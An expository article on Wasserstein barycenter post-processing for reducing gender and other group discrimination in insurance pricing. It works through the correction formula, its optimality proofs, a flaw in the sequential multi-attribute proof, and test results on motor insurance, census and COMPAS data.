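# Arthur Charpentier's Wasserstein barycenter methods for reducing discrimination in insurance pricing

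## How the method corrects an insurance premium

Insurers price policies using models that predict each customer's claims. The predictions often differ between groups, such as men and women, even when the insurer leaves the group out of the data. In *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) proposed a correction that changes the model's predictions but not the model itself, an approach machine-learning researchers call post-processing. The correction moves every group's predictions onto one common distribution of prices, the Wasserstein barycenter, which is a kind of average of the groups' own distributions. Of all the distributions the groups could share, it requires the smallest total squared change to the original predictions.

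### The authors and their 2023 papers

Arthur Charpentier is an actuary and a professor of mathematics at the Université du Québec à Montréal. Since 2023 he has led a project on insurance pricing funded by the SCOR Foundation, which belongs to a French reinsurer. The foundation's *Fairness of predictive models* describes the project. François Hu wrote his doctoral thesis on fairness and labelling in insurance while working as a data scientist at Société Générale's insurance arm. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Charpentier at the Université de Montréal from 2022 to 2024, then joined the Paris research group of Milliman, an actuarial consultancy. Philipp Ratz came from the Swiss insurer La Mobilière and began a doctorate under Charpentier in 2021.

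Hu, Ratz and Charpentier wrote five papers together in 2023, all building on a formula derived in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020). The original formula
 covered one prediction and one sensitive attribute, with salaries as the example. The insurance paper applied it to premiums. *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* extended it to a model that makes several predictions from one shared representation of the data. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* handles several sensitive attributes, such as gender and age, by correcting for one after another.

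The remaining two papers are less directly related to pricing. *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification* (Ratz, Hu and Charpentier, 2023) uses the size of each correction to identify which parts of an image lead to a biased prediction. *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) lets the user choose the shape of the common distribution in advance, such as a bell curve for university grades.

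### The pure premium, and why deleting an attribute fails

The quantity to correct is the pure premium: the expected yearly claim cost of a policyholder, given what the insurer knows about them. If $Y$ is the yearly claim cost and $x$ stands for the policyholder's known characteristics, the pure premium is

$$\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

No insurer knows $\mu$ exactly. It trains a base model $m$ on past claims and uses the model's predictions instead.

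The average of the true pure premiums over a whole portfolio equals the average claim. Charpentier and colleagues want any trained model to meet the same condition, $E[m(X)] = E[Y]$, which they call the balance property. A model without this property collects too much money or too little, however well it prices individual customers. The property doesn't limit how the insurer divides the total among customers, so a portfolio can be perfectly balanced while one group pays twice as much as another.

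Deleting the gender or race column from the data does not stop an insurer from charging by gender or race, because other columns carry much of the same information. *EquiPy* (Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software package for the method, gives the example of body height, which correlates strongly with sex. A model that has height but not sex can still recover a good part of the difference between the sexes.

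Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance pricing*, show where the information gets in. With two groups, A and B, the pure premium without the group splits into

$$\mu(x) = \mu(x, A)\,P(A \mid x) + \mu(x, B)\,P(B \mid x),$$

where $P(A \mid x)$ is the probability that somebody with characteristics $x$ belongs to group A. The premium is thus an average of what the insurer would charge a member of each group, and the weights amount to a guess at the customer's group. Suppose that members of A cost 600 a year and members of B cost 400, wherever they live. In a postcode where 80% of customers belong to A, the premium comes to 0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 560. In a postcode where 20% do, it comes to 440. Living in one place or the other has no effect on claims here, and the difference of 120 comes entirely from postcode standing in for the group. This is proxy discrimination. Direct discrimination,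 by contrast, means that the price depends openly on the attribute itself.

In real cases, a proxy can also measure something relevant, as in Charpentier and colleagues' example of redlining. In 1935 a US federal agency began mapping more than 200 cities by the security of real-estate investment, and it outlined in red the neighborhoods it considered riskiest. Those neighborhoods had many dilapidated buildings, which might justify a higher premium on a house. Sociologists noticed in the 1970s that they also had a high proportion of Black residents. An actuary who has data only on whole neighborhoods can hardly separate the condition of the houses from the race of the residents.

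The barycenter correction therefore uses the sensitive attribute in both the base model and the adjustment. Ratz and colleagues call this "somewhat paradoxical" and cite earlier empirical and theoretical work in which methods that ignored the attribute produced less fair results than methods that used it.

### Weak and strong demographic parity

The method corrects premiums to achieve demographic parity, the requirement that predictions not depend on group membership. This requirement has a weaker and a stronger form.

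Weak demographic parity holds when the average prediction is the same in every group. Hu and Boumezoued (2025), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in insurance*, give the example of a fraud score that averages 2% for women and 2% for men. Strong demographic parity holds when the whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group. For any given price, the same share of each group then pays that price or less. Strong parity implies weak parity, but not the reverse. If everybody in one group pays 500, while half of the other group pays 100 and half pays 900, both groups pay 500 on average, so weak parity holds but strong parity does not.

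(The word "weak" has a second use in this literature. In the multi-task paper Hu and colleagues apply it to yes-or-no decisions: the same share of each group passes a fixed threshold. For premiums, the definition by averages is the relevant one.)

The barycenter method aims at strong parity. To reach it, one has to compare whole distributions, and then find one in the middle.

### Ranks, distances and the barycenter

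In a small example portfolio, group A has 60% of the policyholders and group B has 40%. The base model prices a third of group A at 400, a third at 500 and a third at 900. In group B, it prices a third at 300, a third at 400 and a third at 500. The average premium is 600 in A, 400 in B and 520 over the whole portfolio.

A person's rank is the share of their own group whose premium is no higher than theirs. Someone in group A with a premium of 500 has rank 2/3, because two thirds of the group pay 500 or less. The cumulative distribution function $F_A$ turns a premium in group A into a rank, and the quantile function $Q_A$ turns a rank back into a premium. So $F_A(500) = 2/3$ and $Q_A(2/3) = 500$. The premium at the same rank in group B is $Q_B(2/3) = 400$.

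The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions lie by the effort of turning one into the other. Imagine changing A's premiums until they look exactly like B's, at a cost equal to the square of each change. Many plans would do it. Since both groups already contain the prices 400 and 500, one might leave those alone and move only the 900s, down to 300. That is one change of 600, and its square is 360,000. The alternative is to match equal ranks: 400 goes to 300, 500 to 400, and 900 to 500. The squares of these three changes add up to only 180,000. Under squared costs and with single numbers, matching equal ranks is always the cheapest plan. (If the cost were the plain difference, the two plans would tie at 600.) The squared Wasserstein distance is then simply the average squared gap between the two quantile functions:

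$$W_2^2(A,B) = \int_0^1 \bigl(Q_A(u) - Q_B(u)\bigr)^2\,du.$$

In the example it is 180,000 / 3 = 60,000, and the distance itself is about 245.

Charpentier and colleagues discuss several other measures of distance. Total variation, for instance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It equals one third between A and B, and would still equal one third if A's top price were 9,000 instead of 900. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how much money separates the groups, which matters when comparing price distributions.

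The barycenter follows from the same idea. An ordinary weighted average of some numbers is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. Put distributions in place of the numbers, and the Wasserstein distance in place of the ordinary one, and the result is the Wasserstein barycenter:

$$\text{the distribution } \nu \text{ that minimizes } \sum_s p_s\, W_2^2(\nu_s, \nu),$$

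where $\nu_s$ is the distribution of premiums in group $s$ and $p_s$ is that group's share of policyholders. Because the distance compares equal ranks, the problem breaks up into a separate ordinary average at each rank. At the lowest rank in the example, A has 400 and B has 300, so the barycenter has 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 300 = 360.

The barycenter contains the prices 360, 460 and 740, each with a one-third share. Pooling the customers gives a different distribution, which still contains the prices 300, 400, 500 and 900 in unequal shares.

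### The corrected premium

For a person with characteristics $x$ in group $s$, the corrected premium is

$$m^{\star}(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{s'}\bigl(F_s(m(x,s))\bigr).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

1. Take the base model's premium for the person, $m(x,s)$, and find its rank within the person's own group, $F_s(m(x,s))$.
2. Read off the premium that stands at that rank in every group, $Q_{s'}$ for each group $s'$, the person's own included.
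3. Average those premiums, with each group's share of policyholders as its weight.

The customer in A with a premium of 900 has rank 1, the top of the group. The premium at the same rank in B is 500, so the corrected premium is 0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 500 = 740. The customer at the top of B also has rank 1 and therefore gets the same corrected premium. The table shows the results for all customers, alongside those of rescaling, a simpler method that multiplies all premiums in a group by one factor.

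| Group and rank | Base model | Barycenter | Rescaled by group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lowest third | 400 | 360 | 347 |
| A, middle third | 500 | 460 | 433 |
| A, highest third | 900 | 740 | 780 |
| B, lowest third | 300 | 360 | 390 |
| B, middle third | 400 | 460 | 520 |
| B, highest third | 500 | 740 | 650 |
| Average of A | 600 | 520 | 520 |
| Average of B | 400 | 520 | 520 |
| Average of portfolio | 520 | 520 | 520 |

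After the barycenter correction, both groups face the same three prices in the same proportions, which is strong parity. Members of A pay 80 less on average and members of B pay 120 more. The portfolio average stays at 520 because the weights are the groups' actual shares, 60% for A and 40% for B, so the total decrease equals the total increase. Members of B's two cheaper thirds pay 60 more each, while members of its most expensive third pay 240 more, because A's prices exceeded B's by the most at that rank.

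Ratz and colleagues treat the difference between the corrected and the original prediction as a measure of discrimination or favoritism towards the individual. In a wage model, a positive difference means the original prediction was too low, so the person was underpaid. For premiums, a negative difference indicates discrimination, so the 160 taken off at the top of A would count as earlier discrimination and the 240 added at the top of B as favoritism.

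Many other price lists would also achieve parity. The insurer could charge everyone 520, move B onto A's prices rank by rank, or move A onto B's. The barycenter stays closer to the base model than any of these. Its mean squared change over the portfolio is 14,400, compared with 24,000 for putting everyone on A's prices, 36,000 for B's prices and about 40,300 for the flat premium. Using one group's prices for everyone would also bring in an average of 600 per policy with A's prices or 400 with B's, while the base model predicts average claims of 520. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the distributions, no prediction satisfying strong parity has a smaller expected squared error than the barycenter.

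The insurer does not know the functions $F$ and $Q$, so it estimates them from a sample of customers. It runs the base model on the sample and sorts the premiums within each group. For a new customer, it finds the position of their premium in their own group's list, then looks up the premiums at the same relative position in the other groups' lists. The sample must record each person's group, but it does not have to include claims, because the method corrects only the model's predictions. The base model can be of any type.

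If the base model gave everybody in group A the same premium, they would all share one rank and the formula would give them all the same price, while prices in group B would still vary. Chzhen and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random number, on the order of 0.00001, to each prediction.

### Comparison with rescaling by group means

Rescaling is the simpler alternative, and anyone can check it by hand. The insurer multiplies each premium by the ratio of the portfolio average to the average of the customer's group. In the example, this factor is 520/600, or about 0.87, for A and 520/400, or 1.3, for B. In the French motor data that Charpentier and colleagues use, the same calculation raises women's predicted claim probability by about 6% and lowers men's by 3%. In the seminar abstract *Using optimal transport to quantify and mitigate unfair insurance predictions*, Charpentier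 proposes barycenters as the replacement for this "simple scaling".

The last column of the table shows why. Rescaling brings both groups' average premiums to 520. In the lowest third, a member of B now pays 390 and a member of A pays 347. In the middle third, they pay 520 and 433. The order reverses in the top third, where a member of B pays 650 and a member of A pays 780. Weak parity therefore holds but strong parity fails, because multiplying each group's premiums by a single factor cannot change the shape of their distribution. The two methods agree exactly only when one group's original premiums are the same multiple of the other's at every rank. In the example, A's original premiums are 1.33 times B's at the lowest rank, 1.25 times in the middle and 1.8 times at the top, so A's long upper tail remains after rescaling.

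Both methods can charge different premiums to customers with the same predicted cost. Suppose the base model prices two customers at 400, one in group A and one in group B. This is the lowest premium in A and the middle one in B. The barycenter correction charges the first customer 360 and the second 460, because it sets premiums by a person's rank within their own group. Chzhen and colleagues state the principle for salaries, writing that two candidates with the same rank in their respective groups should receive the same pay. Actuaries' main objection to applying it to insurance is that two people with equal expected claims can pay different premiums because of their group. Rescaling separates the two customers in this example even more, to 347 and 520.

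## What has been proved, and under which conditions

In 2020, two teams independently proved that the barycenter correction achieves strong parity with the smallest possible loss of accuracy when there is a single prediction and a single sensitive attribute. To achieve this parity, the correction can result in different premiums for two customers with the same expected claims. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier's extension to several predictions treats each one separately, which may be less than an insurer needs. The proof of their extension to several attributes has a gap.

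### The optimality theorem for one attribute

Chzhen and colleagues proved the theorem in the paper that introduced the premium formula. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, gave a shorter proof of a more general result. Both teams start from the ideal base model, which is the true pure premium $\mu(x,s)$ of a customer with characteristics $x$ in group $s$. The argument has four steps:

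1. For any prediction $g$, the squared error splits into two parts: $E(Y-g)^2 = E(Y-\mu)^2 + E(\mu-g)^2$. The split works because claims deviate from $\mu$ by zero on average for every type of customer. No prediction can reduce the first part, so the most accurate fair prediction is the one closest to $\mu$.
2. If $g$ satisfies strong parity, its predictions have one distribution $\nu$ in every group. Within group $s$, replacing $\mu$ by $g$ turns the group's distribution $\nu_s$ into $\nu$. The mean squared change is therefore at least $W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$, the cost of the cheapest way to do that.
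3. Over the whole portfolio, the change is at least $\sum_s p_s W_2^2(\nu_s,\nu)$. The barycenter makes this sum smallest, so no fair prediction can have a smaller change than the barycenter's sum.
4. The barycenter correction matches equal ranks, the cheapest plan in every group, so it reaches the minimum.

The proof also shows that, with two groups, parity adds $p_A\,p_B\,W_2^2(A,B)$ to the squared error. In the example portfolio, this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 60,000 = 14,400, the mean squared change found earlier.

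Le Gouic and colleagues proved the same kind of formula for the smallest mean squared change in predictions under any fairness rule that depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group. One such rule is weak parity, which requires only that the groups have the same average premium. The smallest change that achieves it adds a fixed amount to every premium in a group, here −80 in A and +120 in B. The mean squared change is then 0.6 × 80² + 0.4 × 120² = 9,600. Giving the two distributions the same shape as well accounts for the remaining 4,800.

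### What the theorem assumes

Steps 2 to 4 also work with any trained model $m$ in place of the unknown $\mu$, so the corrected premium is always the closest prediction to $m$ that satisfies strong parity. Whether it is also close to the claims depends on how well $m$ predicts them.

Chzhen and colleagues gave separate guarantees for parity and for accuracy when the insurer estimates everything from data. The parity guarantee holds for any base model. It limits the largest difference, over all prices, between the shares of two groups that pay that price or less. On average, this difference is at most $6/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of customers sampled from the smaller group. With 10,000 customers in that sample, the bound is about six percentage points.

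The accuracy guarantee, that the corrected premium approaches the ideal fair premium as the data grow, requires two further conditions. The base model must approach $\mu$, and the density of premiums in each group must stay between two positive limits. Chzhen and colleagues call the lower limit "rather strong". Insurance portfolios often have a long, thin tail of very high premiums, which would violate the lower limit.

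The optimality theorem requires only that premiums vary continuously within each group, so that no single price applies to a noticeable share of customers. Real tariffs often put many customers in one rating class at one price. Matching ranks may then require splitting these customers among several prices in the barycenter. Le Gouic and colleagues showed that the best fair prediction in such cases can involve a random draw, so chance decides which of two identical customers pays more. The example portfolio also has ties, but its thirds match across the groups, so no draw is needed.

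The insurer must also know each customer's group when it sets the price. Chzhen and colleagues left the case without this information to future work.

### Balance and order

Charpentier and colleagues state that the corrected premium has the balance property and prove it in one line. A slightly longer derivation makes the conditions visible. A randomly chosen customer of group $s$ is equally likely to have any rank $u$ between 0 and 1. The average corrected premium in the group is therefore

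$$\int_0^1 \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\,Q_{s'}(u)\,du = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\,E[m(X,S) \mid S=s'] = E[m(X,S)].$$

The first equality holds because averaging a group's quantile function over all ranks gives the group's average premium. Every group's average premium thus becomes the base model's portfolio average, 520 in the example.

This derivation does not use claims data. The correction preserves the base model's average, whether or not that average is right. If the model predicts an average of 520 and claims average 550, the insurer is 30 short per policy both before and after the correction. This can easily happen in practice, and Charpentier and colleagues observed departures from balance in the base models for the French motor data.

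Balance also depends on the mix of customers. Suppose the new prices attract members of A, who now pay less, and A's share of the portfolio rises from 60% to 70%. Premiums still average 520, but predicted claims now average 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 400 = 540. The insurer would have to recompute the barycenter with the new shares.

The correction never reverses the order of two premiums within a group, because a customer with a higher premium has a higher rank and therefore gets a higher corrected premium. An insurer keeps its ranking of risks among men and among women, but not its ranking of all customers together.

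### Partial correction

An insurer can also go only part of the way. Hu and colleagues, in their paper on sequential correction, mix the fair premium with the original one:

$$m^{\varepsilon}(x,s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,m^{\star}(x,s) + \varepsilon\,m(x,s).$$

The relaxation level $\varepsilon$ is the share of the original unfairness that the insurer allows to remain, so 0 means full correction and 1 means none. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the customer at the top of A pays 0.75 × 740 + 0.25 × 900 = 780, and the customer at the top of B pays 0.75 × 740 + 0.25 × 500 = 680. The gap between them falls from 400 to 100, and the gap at every other rank also shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

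A partial correction reduces the loss of accuracy proportionally more than it reduces the fairness gain. Each premium moves by only $1-\varepsilon$ of the full correction, so the mean squared change is $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ times the full amount. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the insurer removes half of the gap, and the mean squared change is 3,600, a quarter of 14,400. Hu and colleagues rely on earlier work by Chzhen and Schreuder for the result that no other prediction reaches the same level of unfairness with a smaller squared error.

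### Several predictions at once

Insurers often predict how many claims a customer will make in a year and how much each claim will cost, then multiply the two. A multi-task model can make both predictions from one shared representation of the data. In their multi-task paper, Hu and colleagues require each prediction to satisfy strong parity on its own. They proved that, under this requirement, the model with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors corrects each prediction with its own barycenter, using the one-attribute formula.

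The parity requirement doesn't link the predictions to each other, so the sum of the errors is smallest when each error is as small as it can be. The shared representation could still link them, so the proof assumes a neural network flexible enough to produce all the corrected predictions together. The result holds for any positive weights on the errors. It also covers yes-or-no predictions, provided the insurer corrects the predicted probability rather than the final decision. The same share of each group then passes any threshold the insurer chooses.

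Predicted claim frequency and predicted average claim cost can each satisfy strong parity while their product, the premium, does not. Suppose half of the men have a predicted frequency of 0.05 claims a year and the other half 0.15. Suppose also that half of all the men have a predicted average cost of 1,000 and the other half 3,000, and that the same proportions hold among women. Both predictions already satisfy strong parity, so the correction changes neither.

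Now suppose that high frequency goes with high cost among men, but with low cost among women:

| Customers | Frequency | Cost per claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the men | 0.15 | 3,000 | 450 |
| Other half of the men | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Half of the women | 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Other half of the women | 0.05 | 3,000 | 150 |

Men pay 250 on average and women pay 150, so the premiums fail even weak parity.

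An insurer can avoid this by multiplying first and then correcting the premium as a single prediction. With equal numbers of men and women, the barycenter has two equally common prices, 100 and 300. Men at 50 move to 100 and men at 450 move to 300. The women all start at 150, so the insurer has to assign half of them to 100 and half to 300 at random, which would be hard to explain to a customer.

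Hu and colleagues describe their approach as marginal, meaning that it handles one prediction at a time. They expect that a version handling all predictions jointly would have no similar formula.

### Several attributes

With more than one sensitive attribute, parity can have two meanings. Marginal parity means that premiums have the same distribution for women and men, and the same distribution for young and old customers. Joint parity means that premiums have the same distribution for every combination of attributes, such as young women or old men. Joint parity implies marginal parity, but not the reverse.

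An insurer could reach joint parity by treating every combination of attributes as its own group and applying the one-attribute theorem. But the number of groups grows quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32 groups, and some of them may contain very few customers. Hu and colleagues add that merging the attributes makes it hard to trace each one's effect, or to relax the correction more for age than for gender.

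Hu and colleagues proposed sequential correction, which handles one attribute at a time. The insurer applies the one-attribute formula for gender, ignoring age, and then corrects the resulting premiums for age with the same formula, ignoring gender. According to their theorem, this gives the same premiums as the joint barycenter, in either order. A relaxed version has a separate $\varepsilon$ for each attribute, and they claim that order doesn't matter there either.

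### The gap in the sequential proof

The proof starts from the fact that, for distributions of single numbers, a barycenter of barycenters is the overall barycenter as long as the weights match. With gender and age, Hu and colleagues take one barycenter of young women and young men, and another of old women and old men. The barycenter of these two results is the joint barycenter. Each gender correction in the proof therefore takes place within one age level.

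The published formula instead pools the ages and compares all women with all men. Pooling customers differs from averaging their premiums at equal ranks, and it can hide a gap completely. The following calculation shows this for four subgroups of equal size, with premiums spread evenly over the ranges in the table.

| Subgroup | Base model | Published sequential correction | Joint barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
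| Young women | 100–200 | 100–200 | 150–250 |
| Old women | 200–300 | 200–300 | 150–250 |
| Young men | 200–300 | 200–300 | 150–250 |
| Old men | 100–200 | 100–200 | 150–250 |

Half of the women pay between 100 and 200 and half pay between 200 and 300, so women's premiums are spread evenly over 100 to 300. The same is true for men, for the young and for the old. Premiums therefore already satisfy strong parity for each attribute alone, so the one-attribute formula changes nothing, whichever attribute comes first. Yet young women pay 100 less on average than young men. In the joint barycenter, the premium at rank $u$ is the average of $100+100u$ and $200+100u$, or $150+100u$, so every subgroup's premiums are spread evenly over 150 to 250. The premiums are continuous, so the example meets the theorem's conditions.

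This portfolio also conflicts with a related claim in the paper. Hu and colleagues define total unfairness as the sum of the unfairness for each attribute alone, and state that the joint barycenter is the most accurate prediction for which this sum is zero. But here the sum is already zero for the base model, which loses no accuracy, whereas the joint barycenter moves every premium by 50. The definition therefore measures marginal parity, while the joint barycenter is the optimum for joint parity. Hu and colleagues motivate their work with "fairness gerrymandering", in which a model looks fair for a few chosen groups but not for subgroups within them, yet their measure cannot detect it in this portfolio.

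The order of the corrections can matter as well. A portfolio of eight customers, one price per customer, is enough to show it:

| Subgroup | Base model | After the age correction |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 100 | 150 |
| Old women | 200, 200, 300 | 150, 150, 250 |
| Young men | 100, 200, 200 | 150, 250, 250 |
| Old men | 300 | 250 |
| Average of women | 200 | 175 |
| Average of men | 200 | 225 |

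Women and men both start with the prices 100, 200, 200 and 300, so a gender correction has no effect. The young pay 100, 100, 200 and 200, and the old pay 200, 200, 300 and 300. Averaging the young and old prices at each rank gives both groups 150, 150, 250 and 250. But most of the women are old and most of the men are young, so the age correction lowers women's average premium and raises men's.

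An insurer that corrects for gender first and age second finishes with a gender gap of 50 that the base model did not have. In the opposite order, the gender correction comes last and brings both averages to 200. (To avoid ties, one can spread each price evenly over the 100 above it. All averages then rise by 50 and the gaps stay the same.)

In general, only the attribute that the insurer corrects last is sure to reach parity. The relaxed version for several attributes has the same gap, because Hu and colleagues derive it from the theorem on order. Fernandes Machado and colleagues repeated the formula and the claim about order in 2025. In their test on census data, however, unfairness by ethnicity rose slightly again after the later correction for sex, though sampling error could also explain the rise.

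The published formula reaches the joint barycenter in the simple case where each attribute adds a fixed amount to the premium and the attributes are independent of each other and of everything else that affects the premium. Each correction then shifts whole groups up or down by a constant and leaves the other attributes' gaps unchanged.

An insurer can always reach the joint barycenter by following the proof instead of the formula. In the portfolio with four subgroups, a young woman with a premium of 120 has rank 0.2 among young women, and the premium at that rank among young men is 220. The insurer averages the two premiums, weighting women and men by their shares of the age group, so her corrected premium is 170. It does the same among the old. Women and men in the same age group then have the same distribution of premiums, so the insurer can pool them for the age correction. The result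 is the same whichever order the insurer corrects the attributes in.

However, the first step requires a separate distribution for every combination of attributes, which sequential correction was meant to avoid. If the smallest combination has 100 customers, Chzhen and colleagues' bound on the remaining difference between groups is about 60 percentage points, which guarantees very little.

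## What tests on data show

Charpentier, Hu and Ratz published the first tests of their correction in 2023, together with the theory. In most of these tests, the correction removed more than 80% of the measured gap between groups and made the predictions slightly less accurate. Only one test used insurance data, and they reported no fairness or accuracy scores for it. The results also depend on the base model and the size of each group.

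### French motor insurance

Charpentier and colleagues took a public set of French car insurance policies and kept those that ran for more than 90% of a year. The main driver was a man in 7,973 of them and a woman in 4,464. Of the men, 8.94% made a claim, compared with 8.20% of the women. The researchers used three base models to predict each driver's probability of making a claim. One was logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes. The other two, gradient boosting and a random forest, were machine-learning models that combine many decision trees.

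The table gives the corrected probability for drivers with a given first prediction, next to the result of rescaling by group means.

| Driver and first prediction | Rescaling | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 10% | 9.46% | 9.83% | 9.66% | 8.92% |
| Woman, 10% | 11.12% | 10.38% | 10.49% | 12.80% |
| Man, 20% | 18.91% | 19.50% | 18.68% | 18.26% |
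| Woman, 20% | 22.25% | 20.77% | 21.63% | 21.12% |
| Driver over 65, 20% | 18.85% | 19.78% | 23.79% | 12.54% |
| Young driver, 20% | 14.84% | 21.82% | 18.09% | 9.93% |

For gender, the three models mostly give similar corrections. For age, even the direction of the correction varies by model. Young drivers claim more often than others, so one would expect a correction to lower their predictions. The correction halves a prediction of 20% with the random forest but raises it to 21.82% with logistic regression.

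The difference comes from the ranks. Judging by the rescaling factors, about 14% of the drivers count as young. A young driver's corrected prediction is therefore a weighted average, with 14% of the weight on their own prediction and 86% on that of the older driver at the same rank. The table implies that this older driver's prediction is about 22% in the logistic regression, 18% in gradient boosting and 8% in the random forest.

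The three figures may not describe the same driver, since a driver at 20% in one model may be at 12% in another. Still, an insurer that replaces its base model could turn a discount for some young drivers into a surcharge. The optimality theorem guarantees only the closest fair prediction to whichever model the insurer has chosen, so it cannot be used to decide whether the discount or the surcharge is right. Charpentier and colleagues do not report which of the three models predicted claims best.

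The small number of young drivers in the sample, about 1,700, may add to the disagreement. If 5% of them had predictions above 20%, the rank of a driver at that level would depend on about 85 people.

The preprint's text and results table disagree on two numbers. The factor for rescaling women's predictions is 1.058 in the text but 1.11 in the table. The first follows from the claim rates, since 8.67% (the rate for all drivers) divided by 8.20% (the rate for women) is about 1.058. The second would fit claim rates of about 7.8% for women and 9.2% for men. The workshop slides by Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance via Wasserstein Barycenters*, present the gender results only as graphs, so they do not show which factor is correct. The age limit for young drivers is 30 in the text and 25 in the table. The gender factor affects only the rescaling column, but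 the age limit determines which drivers count as young in the last row.

### Other corrections on an insurer's data

Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, tested several corrections on an insurer's confidential data for glass-breakage cover. They described the barycenter method but did not test it. They confirmed that leaving gender out of the model does little to reduce the gap in premiums. Men's average predicted premium was 35% higher than women's when the model used gender and still 27% higher when it did not.

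Deleting more variables weakened the link between premiums and gender but made predictions less accurate. Moriah and colleagues removed four variables that vary with gender, including the price of the vehicle. A measure of the dependence between premium and gender, which is zero when the two are unrelated, fell from 29% to 18%. The typical prediction error (root mean squared error) rose by 3.9%, from 164.21 to 170.61 euros.

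Their figures also show that an insurer could change its prices a great deal and still report almost no loss of accuracy. The average premium was about 30 euros for a year of cover. The typical prediction error was more than five times as large, because most customers claim nothing and a few claim hundreds of euros. Suppose the base model is accurate and a correction moves every premium up or down by 10 euros, a third of the average. The mean squared error would rise only from 26,965 to 27,065, and the typical error from 164.21 to 164.51 euros.

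### Census and recidivism data

In their multi-task paper, Hu and colleagues trained neural networks on 58,650 census records from California to predict a person's income and whether they had moved home, with gender as the sensitive attribute. A second test used 6,172 records from COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The networks predicted reoffending and violent reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute. Hu and colleagues trained on 80% of the records, tested on the rest, and repeated each test on 20 random resamples.

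They measured unfairness by comparing the share of each group with predictions at or below a given value, then taking the largest difference across all values. A score of 0.109 means a largest difference of 10.9 percentage points. For the yes-or-no predictions, they measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

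| Prediction | Accuracy measure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Squared error of log income (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| Moving home | AUC | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Reoffending | AUC | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.289 | 0.052 |
| Violent reoffending | AUC | 0.686 | 0.649 | 0.289 | 0.053 |

The loss of accuracy varies. The error in predicting income rises by about 2%. For predictions of violent reoffending, the AUC falls by 0.037, which is a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

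Much of the remaining unfairness could be sampling error. Even if two equally large groups had identical distributions of predictions, test samples of this size would show an average gap of about 0.016 for the census data and 0.05 for COMPAS. The unfairness scores after correction are barely higher, so these tests are consistent with nearly complete parity. However, the COMPAS sample is small enough that a real gap of a few percentage points would be hard to detect.

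In the income test, the correction for parity raised the protected group's highest predictions but lowered its lowest ones, so it did not help everyone in the group. Correcting premiums this way can likewise raise them for some members of a protected group and lower them for others.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the correction preserves the main benefit of multi-task learning, the ability to use plentiful data on one outcome to predict another. This matters to insurers, who observe the cost of a claim only for customers who make one. When 95% of the income figures were missing from the training data, the corrected multi-task model had an error of 0.687, compared with 0.738 for a separate, uncorrected income model. Because Hu and colleagues had tuned the multi-task model for income, it was worse at predicting who would move home, with an AUC of 0.577 after correction, compared with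 0.640 for a separate, uncorrected model.

### Several attributes and the comparison with Fairlearn

In the largest test, from the paper on sequential correction, Hu and colleagues used 600,041 census records from ten southern US states, with gender and race as sensitive attributes. They trained a gradient boosting model on 64% of the records, estimated the groups' distributions from 16% and tested on the remaining 20%. About 10.7% of the people belonged to the racial minority, so even this group had about 10,000 people in the sample used to estimate the distributions.

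Hu and colleagues define unfairness differently in this paper. For each attribute, they find the group whose predictions differ most from those of the whole population and average the gap over all ranks, then add up the results for all attributes. Their scores therefore cannot be compared with those from the multi-task tests. This measure also misses gaps between combinations of attributes, as the earlier counterexample showed.

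For predictions of log income, unfairness fell from 0.378 to 0.019 and the squared error rose by 9%, from 0.547 to 0.596. For yes-or-no tasks, Hu and colleagues compared their method with one from Fairlearn, a Python package for fairness. The accuracy measure in the table is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model and combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of actual "yes" cases that the model finds.

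| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Sequential correction | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, one attribute | F1 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.730 |
| | Unfairness | 0.170 | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| | Seconds | | 6 | 101 |
| Income above $50,000, two attributes | F1 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| | Unfairness | 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.207 |
| | Seconds | | 11 | 355 |
| Public health insurance | F1 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.574 |
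| | Unfairness | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.119 |
| | Seconds | | 11 | 355 |

Fairlearn's method, called exponentiated gradient, was not built for Hu and colleagues' measure of unfairness, which compares whole distributions. Moriah and colleagues explain that the method turns a fairness rule into limits on group averages. For a yes-or-no task, one such average is the share of each group that gets a "yes".

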